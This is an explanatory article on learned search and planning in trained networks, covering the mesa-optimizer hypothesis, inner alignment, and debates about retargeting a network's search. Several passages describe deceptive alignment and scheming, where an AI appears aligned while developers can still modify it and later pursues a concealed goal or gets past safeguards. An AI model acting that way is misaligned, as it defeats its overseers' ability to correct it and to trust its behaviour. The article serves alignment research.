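# Searching for Learned Search and Planning Inside Trained Neural Networks

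## What does it mean for a trained network to search or plan, and why look for it?

Learned search is search that a neural network acquires through training and carries out within its own computation. Chess engines have searched for decades, but programmers wrote that search as ordinary code that a person can read. A trained network has no such code, so researchers have to examine the numbers inside it to find out whether it compares options before it acts or merely reacts well. Since 2022, several groups have done this with networks that play chess, solve box-pushing puzzles, navigate mazes or write text. Much of the interest goes back to a 2019 hypothesis in AI safety that training can produce a network which pursues an objective by internal search, and that this objective may differ from the one its developers trained for.

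### Networks, policies and world models

A neural network is a mathematical function with a large number of adjustable numbers, its weights. The input (the squares of a board, the pixels of a screen, a stretch of text) enters as a list of numbers. In the simplest design, each layer forms weighted sums of the numbers it receives, puts each sum through a simple nonlinear function and passes the resulting list to the next layer:

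$$h_{l+1} = \sigma(W_l h_l + b_l).$$

Here $W_l$ and $b_l$ are the weights of layer $l$, $\sigma$ is the nonlinear function, and the lists $h_l$ are the network's activations, the numbers it computes on the way from input to output. One run from input to output is a forward pass. Because the number of layers is fixed, a forward pass has a fixed number of sequential steps, so a network cannot keep computing until it finds a good answer, as an ordinary program can. A recurrent network partly avoids this limit by carrying some of its activations over from one pass to the next, which lets a long computation continue across many passes.

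Developers choose a numerical score for performance, and a training algorithm, usually some form of gradient descent, calculates which small change to each weight would improve the score, makes those changes, and repeats the process many times. Nobody picks the individual weights, so the finished network may do its job very well without its developers being able to say what procedure it follows.

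A network that takes in a situation and returns an action is a policy. In reinforcement learning, the network acts in an environment, often a game, and receives a number called the reward after each action. Training changes the network's weights to raise the expected total reward. Some agents also have a world model, a component that predicts which situation will follow from a given action. In model-based reinforcement learning, the agent uses a world model to work out where its actions would lead before it takes them. In model-free reinforcement learning, the agent uses no world model and learns from experience which actions tend to earn reward in which situations.

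These two names describe what the designers built. Gradient descent could still produce weights that make some of a "model-free" agent's activations predict the future, and this would not be visible in the agent's design.

### Three programs in one maze

The terms "heuristic", "plan", "look-ahead" and "search" are easiest to distinguish with a small example. In the grids below, S marks the start, G the goal and # a wall. A program moves up, down, left or right, one square at a time.

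```
  Maze A          Maze B          Maze C

 .  .  .  .      .  .  .  .      .  .  .  .
 .  #  #  G      #  .  .  G      .  #  #  G
 S  .  .  .      S  .  #  .      S  .  .  #
```

Suppose a programmer writes three programs with only Maze A in mind. The first is a lookup table that stores a move for each square, with "right" for the first three squares of the bottom row and "up" for the fourth. The second follows a rule of thumb: move right if the square to the right is free, otherwise move up. The third takes a map of the maze, lists every route from S to G that visits no square twice, counts the steps in each and follows the shortest. Maze A has two such routes, four steps along the bottom and six over the top, so the third program goes along the bottom.

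In Maze A, all three programs make the same moves: right, right, right, up. Someone who saw only those moves could not tell which program was running. In some other mazes, the programs make different moves.

| | Lookup table | Rule of thumb | Route comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze A | goal in 4 steps | goal in 4 steps | goal in 4 steps |
| Maze B | hits a wall after 1 step | goal in 4 steps | goal in 4 steps |
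| Maze C | hits a wall after 2 steps | stuck after 2 steps | goal in 6 steps |

In Maze B, a wall blocks the table's next move, and the table has no entry for that case. The rule of thumb still works, because "otherwise move up" happens to be correct there. Maze C is Maze A with one extra wall in the bottom right corner, which makes the bottom row a dead end. Following the rule of thumb leads into that dead end and no further, because walls block the moves right and up. Comparing routes shows that only the one over the top still reaches the goal.

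A heuristic is a learned rule that maps features of the present situation to an action without working out the action's consequences. The rule of thumb is an example, except that a programmer wrote it. The lookup table is the extreme case, with a separate rule for every situation. A plan is a sequence of future actions represented inside the system. The route comparison produces a plan, "right, right, right, up", before it makes a move. The lookup table contains the same four moves, but as separate entries, and the program looks up each one only when it reaches the corresponding square.

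Look-ahead means using internal representations of future moves or states to choose the present action. It can follow a single line of moves: a program that traced the bottom row of Maze A in advance, found that it ended at G and then took the first step would be looking ahead without comparing alternatives. Search also requires evaluating the predicted outcomes of several whole or partial plans and selecting among them. *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, 2026 slides by Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, defines search in much the same way, as an algorithm that considers many plans and picks the best by some criterion.

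Real networks can be hard to classify. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who worked on this question at the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, described one example to Filan (2025) on the podcast AXRP. He and his colleagues had trained a recurrent network on mazes, and it had learned dead-end filling. This method turns every open square with walls on three sides into a wall, and repeats until only the path from agent to goal remains. In Maze C it would fill the two useless squares of the bottom row and leave the route over the top. In Maze A it would fill nothing, because the two routes form a loop and no square on a loop is a dead end, so it could not choose the four-step route over the six-step one. Garriga-Alonso granted that this could be called planning, but of a kind that works only for this problem. Under the definitions above it is not search, because it never scores one route against another.

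### The mesa-optimizer hypothesis

Most later work uses vocabulary from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it internally searches a space of possibilities for those that score high on an objective function explicitly represented within the system.

That sentence sets several conditions. There must be a space of alternatives, such as outputs, plans or strategies. The system itself must search that space while it runs. It must also contain the objective, as a criterion that scores the alternatives, and the scores must determine what it selects. The route comparison meets all of these conditions, with routes as the alternatives and the number of steps as the criterion. The rule of thumb does not, because it involves only one candidate move at a time and contains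 no representation of the goal.

A mesa-optimizer must also be the product of a learning algorithm. The route comparison does not qualify, because a programmer wrote its search. TreeQN, a reinforcement-learning agent that Hubinger and colleagues cite as an illustration, does not qualify either, because its designers built the tree search into the network. (The prefix "mesa-" is meant as the opposite of "meta-". A meta-optimizer sits one level above the training process, and a mesa-optimizer sits one level below it.) The term refers to the network itself, when the algorithm it implements is a search, rather than to a small agent hidden inside the network.

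Such a case involves two optimizations, each with its own objective:

$$\theta^{*} \approx \arg\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\left[O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)\right], \qquad p^{*} \approx \arg\max_{p \in P}\; O_{\text{mesa}}(\hat{s}(p)).$$

The expression on the left describes training, in which gradient descent, the base optimizer, searches for weights $\theta$ whose policy $\pi_\theta$ scores well on the base objective, such as expected reward. The expression on the right describes how a mesa-optimizer, each time it runs, searches the plans $p$ available to it for one whose predicted outcome $\hat{s}(p)$ scores well on the mesa-objective. Developers write $O_{\text{base}}$, but $O_{\text{mesa}}$ emerges from training as whatever criterion happened to yield good performance. After training, the network's output no longer depends on the base objective.

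The two objectives can give the same rewards throughout training and still differ. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to navigate mazes in which every door is red. The base objective gives a reward of 1 for reaching a door. An internal objective that gives a reward of 1 for reaching something red would produce the same rewards in these mazes, so training would not correct it. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, the agent may then head for the objects. They call such an agent pseudo-aligned, and they call the task of closing the gap between the two objectives the inner alignment problem. The outer alignment problem is choosing a base objective that captures what the developers want.

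The rule of thumb in Maze C failed by getting stuck, which is visible and mostly harmless. A system that searches well for the wrong thing instead finds an efficient route to the wrong place, and in an unfamiliar environment it can devise new ways of getting there. The more capable the search, the further the result can lie from anything the developers tested. Hubinger and colleagues also describe an extreme case, deceptive alignment, in which a capable mesa-optimizer keeps a different objective but models the training process well enough to behave as its developers wish for as long as they can still modify it. They also worry that, even without any mismatch during training, a system may run a powerful optimization that nobody intended and take extreme actions as a result.

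All of this was speculative in 2019, as the paper acknowledged. It stated that the systems of the day did not produce dangerous mesa-optimizers. It also assumed that internal search is enough to give a system a coherent objective, though it conceded in a footnote that search might be neither necessary nor sufficient. The concession matters because an agent could head for red objects using a simple heuristic, without any search, and still go to the wrong place.

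### Why behaviour alone cannot settle the matter

On this definition, whether a system counts as an optimizer depends on the algorithm it runs, not on what it achieves. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle. A designer optimized its shape for that purpose, but the cap itself is not an optimizer because it does not search through anything.

Training selects mostly on behaviour, but in a 2021 interview with Filan, Evan Hubinger, the paper's first author, gave two reasons for defining the term by internal structure. First, safety researchers want to estimate how likely training is to produce an optimizer. Training favours some internal structures over others, so they need to know what an optimizer looks like inside. Second, they care most about situations that did not occur in training. A network with an internal objective and one with a large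 stock of heuristics can match on every training example and then behave differently in new situations, as the programs did in Maze C. Hubinger's example was OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2 at a professional level. It looked as though it was trying to win, but he guessed that it consisted mostly of heuristics that training had selected because they led to wins, with little search.

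Testing a network on many new mazes helps show whether it searches, and later experiments rely on such tests, but neither success nor failure is conclusive. In a small enough game, these tests cannot help at all. The essay *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?* discusses two tic-tac-toe players that play identically, although one calculates the best move from the rules and the other uses a giant table of moves. In larger domains no table could cover every case, but a better heuristic might. For example, the rule "keep your left hand on the wall" gets through Maze C in six steps without comparing any routes. A network that does search may still fail because its internal map is wrong or because its forward pass ends too soon.

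Inspecting a network's internals can also mislead researchers. Filan described to Hubinger a program with a variable named "my_utility", which holds the length of a path, and a function named "my_maximizer", which mistakenly returns the minimum. The program finds the shortest path, but someone who could read only the names would conclude that it finds the longest. Hubinger agreed that the program's real objective is the opposite of the labelled one, and concluded that tools for inspecting networks have to show what a component does. Networks have no variable names, so researchers use methods such as probes and activation patching instead.

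These difficulties explain why nobody could point to an agreed example when the hypothesis appeared. Hubinger and colleagues deliberately gave none. They expected mesa-optimization mainly in more advanced systems, and thought that producing it in a 2019 system would take an artificial set-up. A candidate would also have been hard to check, because researchers could see little of what went on inside networks and had no precise general definition of an optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues thought the closest existing work was meta-learning. Researchers in that field trained a network on many tasks until it could adapt to a new one without further training, then argued from this behaviour that it must be running a learning procedure of its own. When asked in 2021 how often trained networks are mesa-optimizers, Hubinger said he had no idea, but guessed that most were not.

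One reason to look for learned search is that, according to the theoretical essay *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, there is no known way to rule out misaligned mesa-optimizers.

### From hypothesis to experiment

In December 2023, Garriga-Alonso proposed studying the question empirically in a lightning talk at a workshop in New Orleans (Tan, 2024, *NOLA Alignment Workshop 2023*). He described the work as a study of how networks plan internally or, alternatively, as "empirically testing mesa-optimizers" (Garriga-Alonso, 2023, *Understanding Planning in Neural Networks*).

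He was motivated by the danger that the 2019 paper had described, and he added an argument known as instrumental convergence. It holds that an AI system would do better at many possible long-term goals by first acquiring resources. He considered planning towards poorly understood goals the most likely source of existential risk that needs no human intervention, but stressed that it was not all, or even most, of the total risk. He observed that people had long discussed this worry but had done very few experiments on it. He wanted to find out whether trained models do acquire long-term goals, and how to tell.

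He guessed that the network would contain candidate plans, each with an evaluation of how well it serves the objective, and that probes might read these out. His method was to build toy models with a known reward embedded in them, check whether probes could recover it, and then move on to more realistic networks. Planning was very easy to find in his first toy models, which he had come to think were unrealistic. His next subject was a network copied from a 2019 DeepMind study that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto marked squares. Networks of that type solved more puzzles when they had extra time to compute before moving, which suggested to him that they improve their chosen actions iteratively. He left language models aside because their goals, if they have any, seemed hard to probe for.

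The project's 2024 announcement, *Pacing Outside the Box*, stated a more ambitious longer-term aim, which was to detect mesa-optimizers automatically, understand their goals, and modify those goals or the planning procedures to match what developers intend.

In the later conversation with Filan, Garriga-Alonso explained one appeal of the guess about evaluations. If a capable network plans by rating possible futures, its activations should contain a number for each option, and some mechanism should pick the best option and act on it. Researchers might be able to recognise this pattern even if they never understand how the network represents those futures or why it rates one above another. They could then catalogue such mechanisms, or disable them to stop networks from pursuing long-term goals.

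Filan objected that a system that picks its best-scoring action need not have a long-term goal, since it could score actions by whether they involve waving its left arm. Garriga-Alonso replied that his intuition was that networks would store short-term aims more efficiently as ready-made skills, without explicit scoring. He had also begun to doubt that scheming, by which he meant an AI system's concealed pursuit of a goal its developers would not approve of, requires a careful comparison of possible futures. The system might only need to reason briefly that it should appear aligned now because otherwise it can't reach its goal. The mechanism he hoped to find might then be absent from the systems that worried him. Filan accepted this for a system that merely plays along during training, but thought that getting past elaborate safeguards after deployment could take a good deal of planning.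 Garriga-Alonso agreed, and concluded that his first idea of what planning would look like was probably wrong, but that planning was still worth studying.

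## Should training be expected to produce search?

Researchers argued over this question well before they had much evidence from inside networks. A network that searches and one that relies on good heuristics can earn the same score in training, so the argument is mostly about which of the two gradient descent finds more easily. People who expect search point out that a search procedure takes little space to write down. Sceptics answer that it takes a lot of computation to run, and a network gets only a fixed amount.

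### The compression argument

Hubinger and colleagues argued in 2019 that training tends to favour simple solutions, and that search is a simple way to produce complicated behaviour. Storing the right turn for every junction in a maze with 10,000 two-way junctions takes 10,000 bits, or 1,250 bytes. A path-finding program fits into a few hundred characters and solves every other maze too. If training favoured short programs strongly enough, it could produce a general maze solver even if the network had only seen one maze. Chess and Go have far too many positions to store a move for each, but tree search guided by heuristics can be written as a short program and works across all of them.

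They had a related argument about variety. Suppose a network will meet $N$ kinds of situation, each of which needs its own policy. Training can supply $P$ bits of optimization, where one bit halves the set of remaining options. It spends $f(x)$ of them on building a network that does $x$ bits of optimization itself whenever it runs. The rest goes into tuning ready-made responses and has to stretch over all $N$ situations. The best split is then

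$$x^{*} = \arg\max_{x}\left[\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x\right].$$

If $f$ is smooth and rises ever more steeply, the maximum lies where $f'(x) = N$, unless $P$ runs out first. Adding internal search is therefore worthwhile until one more bit of search takes $N$ bits of training. This threshold is ten bits for ten kinds of situation and a million bits for a million kinds.

Hubinger and colleagues called this a toy model, and its weakest assumption is that no two situations share anything. A heuristic such as "protect your king" helps in millions of chess positions, so the tuning effort is not really divided by $N$. The 2019 paper also gave reasons to expect the opposite result. Developers usually use far more computation to train a network than to run it once, which favours heuristics worked out in advance. Gradient descent also improves a network in small steps, so it may never reach a search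 algorithm if a partly formed one does not improve performance.

### General-purpose search

In *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (2022), the alignment researcher John Wentworth used "general-purpose search" to mean any process that takes in a problem or goal from a broad class and returns a plan that solves it. He thought that many sceptics wrongly pictured search as generating whole candidate plans and throwing out the bad ones, a method he agreed is usually very inefficient.

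His everyday example is a trip to the grocery store. A person with a full calendar first looks for a free slot, because time is the tightest constraint, then picks a shop near where they will be, then notices that buying frozen food means going straight home afterwards. Each step rules out a huge number of possible trips without the person having to list and rate them.

Path-finding programs do something similar. A\*, a standard algorithm, keeps a collection of partial routes and extends the one with the smallest sum of distance travelled and estimated distance remaining. The estimate can come from a general method called relaxation, which means dropping some constraints and solving the easier problem. In Maze C, ignoring the walls puts the goal four steps from the start. The true distance is six, but the estimate takes almost no computation, and the same method works for any start and goal.

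Wentworth concluded from such cases that useful heuristics tend to depend much more on the environment than on the goal, so a system can reuse them when its goal changes. He also concluded that search is recursive. A program looking for a route from Los Angeles to Seattle will look for routes from Los Angeles to Sacramento along the way, which is the same kind of problem with a different endpoint. A network that has to solve many subproblems can save space by using one routine for all of them. He guessed that a trained system would contain only a few such routines, and probably just one.

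Wentworth argued that gradient descent is more likely to find a solution that needs fewer weights, because the other weights are free to vary and the solution therefore occupies a larger volume in the space of possible weights. Thane Ruthenis added in a comment that agents often face situations they could not have memorised a response to, which puts direct pressure on them to be general. Wentworth agreed that he had missed this.

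### What search costs

Ivan Vendrov (2022), in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, accepted that the shortest program for a task is usually a search, but denied that gradient descent selects for the shortest program. Human programmers roughly do, because their time costs more than the computer's. An extreme case is a program that sorts a list by shuffling it until it happens to be in order, which is very short but extremely slow. Gradient descent works under different limits, which Vendrov illustrated with at most 50 serial steps, 100 million multiplications and additions per step, and 100 kilobytes of memory for intermediate results. Within those limits, any resources the network uses for search are unavailable for better heuristics.

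He defined search more narrowly than Wentworth did, as evaluating a number of candidates and returning the best, so some of the disagreement is about what "search" means. Wentworth's definition doesn't specify how the plan is found, and critics complained that it could include methods such as solving a system of equations by elimination, which compares no candidates. A\* counts as search under both definitions, and under the one used here, because it scores partial plans against one another.

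After reading Wentworth's essay, Vendrov called general methods for generating heuristics a strong argument and said he had become substantially more inclined to expect something like A\* inside trained networks. However, he thought the point about recursion applied only to recurrent networks, and he still rejected the compression argument. In his view, networks generalise because training with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, finds solutions with small weights, which is not the same as finding solutions with short descriptions. If large models had short descriptions, he would have expected people to be able to shrink a model like GPT-3 by a factor of 10 to 100, but in practice they could manage a factor of about two before performance fell dramatically.

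Lucius Bushnaq replied that a factor of two is a lot. He added that a network's unused degrees of freedom may be spread across combinations of weights, so that nobody can just delete the spare ones. His unfinished mathematics also suggested a link between small weights and simple functions. The compression argument thus depends on a kind of simplicity that neither of them could measure.

While discussing Wentworth's proposal to give a network's internal search a new goal, Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, objected that a model limited to $10^{15}$ operations can't consider $10^{100}$ plans. He found it quite plausible that a model would consider ten plans, or even a million, and choose the best. But then whatever proposed those plans has already done most of the work of finding a good one.

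Suppose a system proposes plans whose quality follows a bell curve, scores each one perfectly, and picks the best. The best of ten plans will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations better than a typical one, and the best of a million about 4.9. Doing 100,000 times as much work improves the chosen plan by another 3.3 standard deviations. That can matter a great deal in a close game, but it won't be enough if all the proposals are very bad.

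Wentworth answered that a system can use relaxation to generate the heuristics it needs for a new problem, so it need not consider absurd numbers of plans. Shah asked why a network that only ever pursues one goal wouldn't acquire heuristics specific to that goal, since those would be more efficient. Wentworth replied that such a network still has to solve many different subproblems, each with its own goal. Shah conceded that a trained network could plausibly work this way and that he had not been thinking about recursion. He still expected systems to be closely tuned to their training domains, with search in a minor role.

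### Direct and amortised optimisation

Conjecture's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, an essay from an AI safety company, supplies vocabulary for this disagreement. A direct optimiser works out the best action afresh in each situation. An amortised optimiser has learned from many solved examples to output a good action immediately. In symbols,

$$a_{\text{direct}}(s) = \arg\max_{a} Q(s,a), \qquad a_{\text{amortised}}(s) = f_{\phi}(s), \quad \phi \approx \arg\min_{\phi'} \sum_i L\big(f_{\phi'}(s_i),\, a_i^{*}\big).$$

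On the left, $Q(s,a)$ is the value of action $a$ in situation $s$, which the system calculates by planning at that moment. On the right, training has already adjusted the weights $\phi$ so that the function $f_\phi$ reproduces known good answers $a_i^{*}$ with as little error $L$ as possible. The word "amortised" comes from spreading a cost over time. Producing the solved examples takes a lot of computation, but each later use takes little.

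Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) did this for chess in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*. They took positions from 10 million human games and had Stockfish, a chess engine that searches, rate every legal move in each position. This produced about 15 billion ratings, which would take a single copy of Stockfish roughly 8,864 days. They then trained transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to predict the ratings. To play a game, ordinary code runs the network once for each legal move and picks the move with the highest predicted rating. Neither the code nor the network was programmed to examine the opponent's replies.

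The largest network reached a blitz rating of 2895 against humans on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster level. It can't have done this by memory alone, since nearly every game soon reaches positions that aren't in the training data. It was still well below Stockfish, the engine it was trained to imitate. In a tournament between programs, the network scored 2299, while Stockfish scored 2711 with the same thinking time as in the training data. Ruoss and colleagues concluded that a transformer can learn to approximate Stockfish's search-based evaluation. Their conclusion is about the network's outputs and leaves open how the network computes them.

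A trained network might reach its answers by search. Conjecture's essay describes a mesa-optimizer as a direct optimizer that forms inside an amortized one, because for some problems the best way to predict the answer is to solve the problem. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues similarly thought it plausible that a plain network trained by reinforcement learning to play chess well would have to learn something like tree search. But impressive moves do not show that a network has learned to search. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), from the team behind the open-source engine Leela Chess Zero, offers as an example of long-term planning a position where its network finds a famous king walk by the grandmaster Nigel Short. A network could find each step of that walk separately, just as the lookup table in Maze A reached the goal without a plan.

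### How much search fits into one forward pass?

A chess position has roughly 30 legal moves on average. Looking three half-moves ahead (one's own move, the opponent's reply, one's own next move) therefore gives

$$30 \times 30 \times 30 = 27{,}000 \text{ lines}.$$

The largest network of Ruoss and colleagues has 16 layers. If each layer examined one line, a forward pass would cover only 16 of the 27,000 lines. Running the network separately for every first move, as they did, still leaves 900 lines for each run. Standard pruning lets a program skip lines that cannot change its choice, but even with the moves in ideal order, the program has to evaluate 929 final positions.

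This rules out exhaustive serial search in a single forward pass, but not a search that considers only a few promising moves at each turn.

| Half-moves ahead | Lines with all 30 moves | Lines with 3 moves per turn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 3 |
| 2 | 900 | 9 |
| 3 | 27,000 | 27 |
| 4 | 810,000 | 81 |

A network also does not have to examine the lines one at a time, because each layer performs many operations in parallel. Vendrov's budget of 5 billion multiplications and additions allows about 185,000 for each of the 27,000 lines. Memory is the tighter limit, since 100 kilobytes leaves less than four bytes per line. With 27 lines, each would get about 3,700 bytes, enough for a fair description of a position. The network would then need heuristics to choose the 27, which is Shah's point again, but it would still be searching.

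The limit also applies only to a single pass. A recurrent network can carry unfinished work into the next pass. A language model can write out candidate plans and read them back, and many current models reason this way at length before answering. In its essay, Conjecture therefore distinguishes optimisers that form within one forward pass from those that form across several. It considers powerful single-pass optimisers hard to build in current architectures, though with considerable uncertainty.

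### Would there be a separate search module?

Even if networks do search, they may not do it in one identifiable place. *Clarifying mesa-optimization*, an essay from a training programme for alignment researchers, compares a network to a grandmaster who has one second to move and must rely on heuristics because there is no time for a tree search. Years of slower analysis shaped those heuristics, so the chosen move approximates what a search would have found.

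The essay predicts a messy stack of heuristics with some search-like parts. One layer might narrow the options, and a later one might evaluate what is left. It expects this mainly because of how feed-forward networks store procedures. A tree search repeats one step many times. An ordinary program stores that step once and loops over it, but a feed-forward network has no loop and would need a new copy of the step in every layer. This weakens the compression argument where it looked strongest, because the search program is short only on a machine that can loop. If the prediction is right, larger models would do more search-like computation, and it would make little sense to ask whether a network has crossed the line into mesa-optimization.

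One commenter drew the opposite conclusion from the essay's claim that networks can pack many computations into the same activations. If they can, a network may well have room for a copy of a search step in every layer, especially if that step reduces errors on many tasks. A reply defending the essay suggested, without much confidence, that the space would probably be better used for something else.

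Another commenter cited experiments in which a 12-layer transformer learned new functions from examples in its input about as well as a small network trained on the same examples for 5,000 steps of gradient descent. Twelve layers cannot carry out 5,000 sequential steps, so the transformer must use a quicker method. It is unclear whether that method should count as optimization. The experiments weaken the claim that a forward pass can only apply rules of thumb, but they tested function fitting, which is a different task from choosing among plans.

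### Where the predictions differ

The clearest disagreement is over whether models reuse the same problem-solving component for different tasks and goals. Wentworth's view predicts that they do. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* predicts that a general model such as GPT-3 uses different internal circuits for chess and for Go, even though one search algorithm could handle both. Wentworth also thought a system's general abilities might jump when it acquires general-purpose search, particularly if it has already learned many general heuristics. The essay instead predicts that search-like abilities will increase gradually with scale, although it allows for sharp jumps in behaviour.

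Small puzzles such as the knapsack problem, where the task is to pack the most valuable set of items without exceeding a weight limit, offer a cleaner test. Programmers solve it with a recursive search or with dynamic programming, which builds up the answer from a table of smaller problems. The essay predicts that a trained network will rediscover neither method, and that the same will hold for networks trained on mazes or chess. A commenter expected dynamic programming to appear whenever the number of layers exceeds the weight limit. The essay's side replied that such a finding would change their view of mesa-optimization quite a bit.

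Allowing extra computation should also help to distinguish the two kinds of optimiser. A direct optimiser can use the extra time to search further and can keep improving, even on a problem unlike any it has encountered before. An amortised optimiser gains little from extra time, because its performance on a new problem depends on how well its training generalises.

Vendrov made an exception for agents in randomised mazes, where heuristics have little advantage because there are few regularities to exploit. He also accepted that recurrence strengthens Wentworth's case. Almost nobody in this debate would therefore be surprised to find search in a recurrent agent trained on constantly varying puzzles, but it would be strong evidence against Wentworth if such an agent used only heuristics. Sceptics would find it much harder to explain search inside a single forward pass of a chess network.

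## Could a network's search be given a new goal?

If training produces a network that searches for the wrong thing, developers might be able to keep the search and change what it searches for. John Wentworth proposed this in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (August 2022), a few days before he published his essay on general-purpose search. He was responding to alignment researchers who often described a complicated training scheme and then added that it would work much better with good interpretability tools, which help people understand what goes on inside a network. Wentworth thought that developers with tools that good could skip the scheme and edit the network's goal directly.

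### Retargeting step by step

The developers first look inside the network for its own concept of what they want it to pursue. This could be human values, what the user intends, what a human would do in its place, or corrigibility, a disposition to accept correction from people. They then find the internal search process. Finally, they rewire that process, or set its input, so that it looks for plans that score well on the chosen concept. In the notation used earlier for a mesa-optimizer, the edit is

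$$\arg\max_{p \in P}\; O_{\text{mesa}}(\hat{s}(p)) \;\;\longrightarrow\;\; \arg\max_{p \in P}\; O_{\text{target}}(\hat{s}(p)).$$

A new goal changes only the criterion and leaves the available plans $P$ and the predicted outcomes $\hat{s}(p)$ the same, so the network keeps what it has learned about the world.

If the goal in Maze A moves to the top left corner, two squares above S, a programmer can retarget the route comparison by changing only the coordinates of G. The program then returns "up, up" and rejects the eight-step route around the other side. The rule of thumb contains no goal to change, so it still outputs "right" and the programmer has to write a new rule.

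Wentworth expected the real procedure to be messier. Developers would probably have to express the target in the network's internal language of concepts rather than find it ready-made. He guessed that "user intention" or "human mimicry" would be easier to express than "human values". Developers would probably also have to repeat the edit throughout training, starting while the search was only partly formed, to keep a misaligned system from developing first.

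Retargeting appealed to Wentworth mainly because it would remove the inner alignment problem completely by letting developers set the mesa-objective themselves. He thought other proposals tended to move the hard part from one black box to another. Retargeting does not help with outer alignment, since someone still has to choose a good target. Wentworth did not consider it robust enough to try on a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be disastrous. He offered it as a baseline, a simple plan whose weak points are easy to see.

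### What the network has to be like

Wentworth named two assumptions. One is that the network has developed a general-purpose search, as the mesa-optimization argument predicts. The other is some version of the natural abstraction hypothesis, the conjecture that different systems learning about the same world arrive at roughly the same concepts. If this hypothesis holds, the network should contain a concept close to the one the developers have in mind.

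The assumption about search requires that the network searches, that its search is separable from its goal and would still work with a different one, and that the goal is stored where an edit can reach it. A network could compare plans by adding up hundreds of small learned preferences across many layers, such as preferences for short routes or for squares near doors. It would be searching, but it would have no single goal to overwrite, and if some of the preferences were changed, the others would still affect which plan it chose.

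Developers could meet some of these conditions by design. One commenter pointed out that retargeting also applies to model-based reinforcement learning, where developers build the search themselves. They would look for the right concepts in the learned world model and set the value attached to each by hand. This approach does not help with a network that learned to search without being designed to.

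Another commenter compared the idea with ROME, a technique for editing single facts in a language model. ROME traces which parts of the model most influence a given fact, then changes the weights slightly so that, for example, the model places the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The commenter wondered whether a similar trace could find the parts that influence a search, and whether a search can be edited like a fact. Nobody in the thread answered. A goal would be harder to edit than a fact in at least one respect, because it has to affect every choice the network makes.

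Wentworth argued that the damage would be limited if either assumption failed. If networks don't share our concepts, interpretability itself may fail, and many rival schemes would fail with it. If networks have no retargetable search, they may not be very dangerous. The second point holds only if dangerous capability requires such a search, and the 2019 paper on mesa-optimization had already acknowledged that a system might have a coherent objective without using search to pursue it.

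### Heuristics built for the old goal

The alignment researcher Mark Xu attacked the idea that search and goal come apart cleanly. His example was Stockfish, the chess engine. Suppose someone wants it to keep as many pawns as possible instead of winning. (Xu's wording was to maximize the largest number of pawns it ever has, which is trivial if taken literally, since each player starts with eight and can never gain one.)

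| Part of the engine | Use in playing to win | Use in keeping pawns |
|---|---|---|
| Move generator | lists the legal moves | same |
| Tree search | compares lines of play | same |
| Position evaluation | estimates who is likely to win | misleading |
| Endgame table | gives the perfect result of positions with few pieces | useless |

An endgame table records which positions are won, drawn or lost, and programmers compute it by working backwards from the end of the game. With a king and one pawn against a lone king, the only way to win is to promote the pawn to another piece. A player who wants to keep pawns must never promote one, so the table would give that player exactly the wrong move. Someone would have to compute a new table from scratch and develop a new way of evaluating positions. Xu thought this would probably take an entirely separate learning process. He added that it is also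 an assumption that equally good heuristics exist for the new goal.

The search still works after such a change, but it becomes less efficient. Suppose an A\* program for Maze A keeps its distance estimates in a table made for the old goal, and someone moves the goal to the top left corner without updating the table. The program still finds the corner, but it first extends routes from at least six squares, including the whole bottom row and the old goal. With correct estimates, it would extend routes from only two squares before reaching the corner.

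In chess the loss would be far greater. With heuristics that narrow each turn to three promising moves, an engine can look nine half-moves ahead by examining about 20,000 lines, but without them it can look only three half-moves ahead by examining 27,000. Xu argued more generally that specialised heuristics multiply the speed of a search, so a fully general algorithm could not compete with a specialised one.

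Shah raised the same problem for A\*. Wentworth again replied that a capable system can generate the heuristics it needs. The Stockfish example partly supports his view. The method of working backwards can produce a table for pawn-keeping as well as for winning, so a system that could run it by itself would recover from the change of goal. But Stockfish can't do that, because its programmers had the general method and put only the results in the engine.

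Wentworth answered Xu that highly specialised systems will not be general intelligences, and that most existential risk comes from general ones. Xu replied that general systems are also better at pursuing some goals than others. Humans can pursue almost any goal, but they are much better at seeking status than at building large cubes of iron. A general AI would also build specialised tools, as humans do, and the easiest tools to build by training are those that optimise something measurable. An AI retargeted towards human values would then face its own alignment problem, because it would lack a method for training tools to pursue a goal it couldn't measure.

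Another commenter thought a retargeted system would not need to be as good at its new goal as at its old one. They argued that with such powerful tools, developers could probably retarget all the relevant AIs, which would then pursue human values inefficiently but well enough. Xu thought even moderate competition would be a serious problem, because he expected the efficiency gap to be like that between an older machine-learning method and modern deep learning. The loss of efficiency depends on how much of a network's skill lies in goal-specific heuristics, and neither of them had measurements from a trained network.

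Developers could also use the same tools only to find a search process and read its goal, then stop a training run that is producing the wrong goal, change the set-up and start again. Evan Murphy, another safety researcher, suggested this as a clumsier route to much the same benefit. Retraining is expensive, but the goal might become stable well before training ends, so developers could stop a bad run early. The new run would also produce heuristics suited to the new goal. But retraining until the goal looks good will also favour networks whose bad goals have been misread as good.

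### Which goal gets replaced

Wentworth and Shah spent much of their discussion working out what kind of system the other had in mind. Murphy prompted the exchange with a question to Shah, and it took place in August 2022 in the comments on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*. The discussion site LessWrong republished it as a dialogue in September 2023.

Shah had been imagining a network that is, as a whole, one A\* search. It turns its input into a high-level description of the world, searches for a plan that serves one fixed goal, carries out the first action and repeats. Wentworth had been imagining one that contains a search routine and uses it on many different problems.

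Shah then asked where the goal was in Wentworth's version. He would not have called such a network a mesa-optimizer, because the routine works on whatever problem it receives, and some other part of the network must determine which problems it receives. He asked whether Wentworth wanted to replace that part with a fixed goal. If the network would still work well afterwards, Shah wondered why gradient descent had not already done this with "reward" as the goal.

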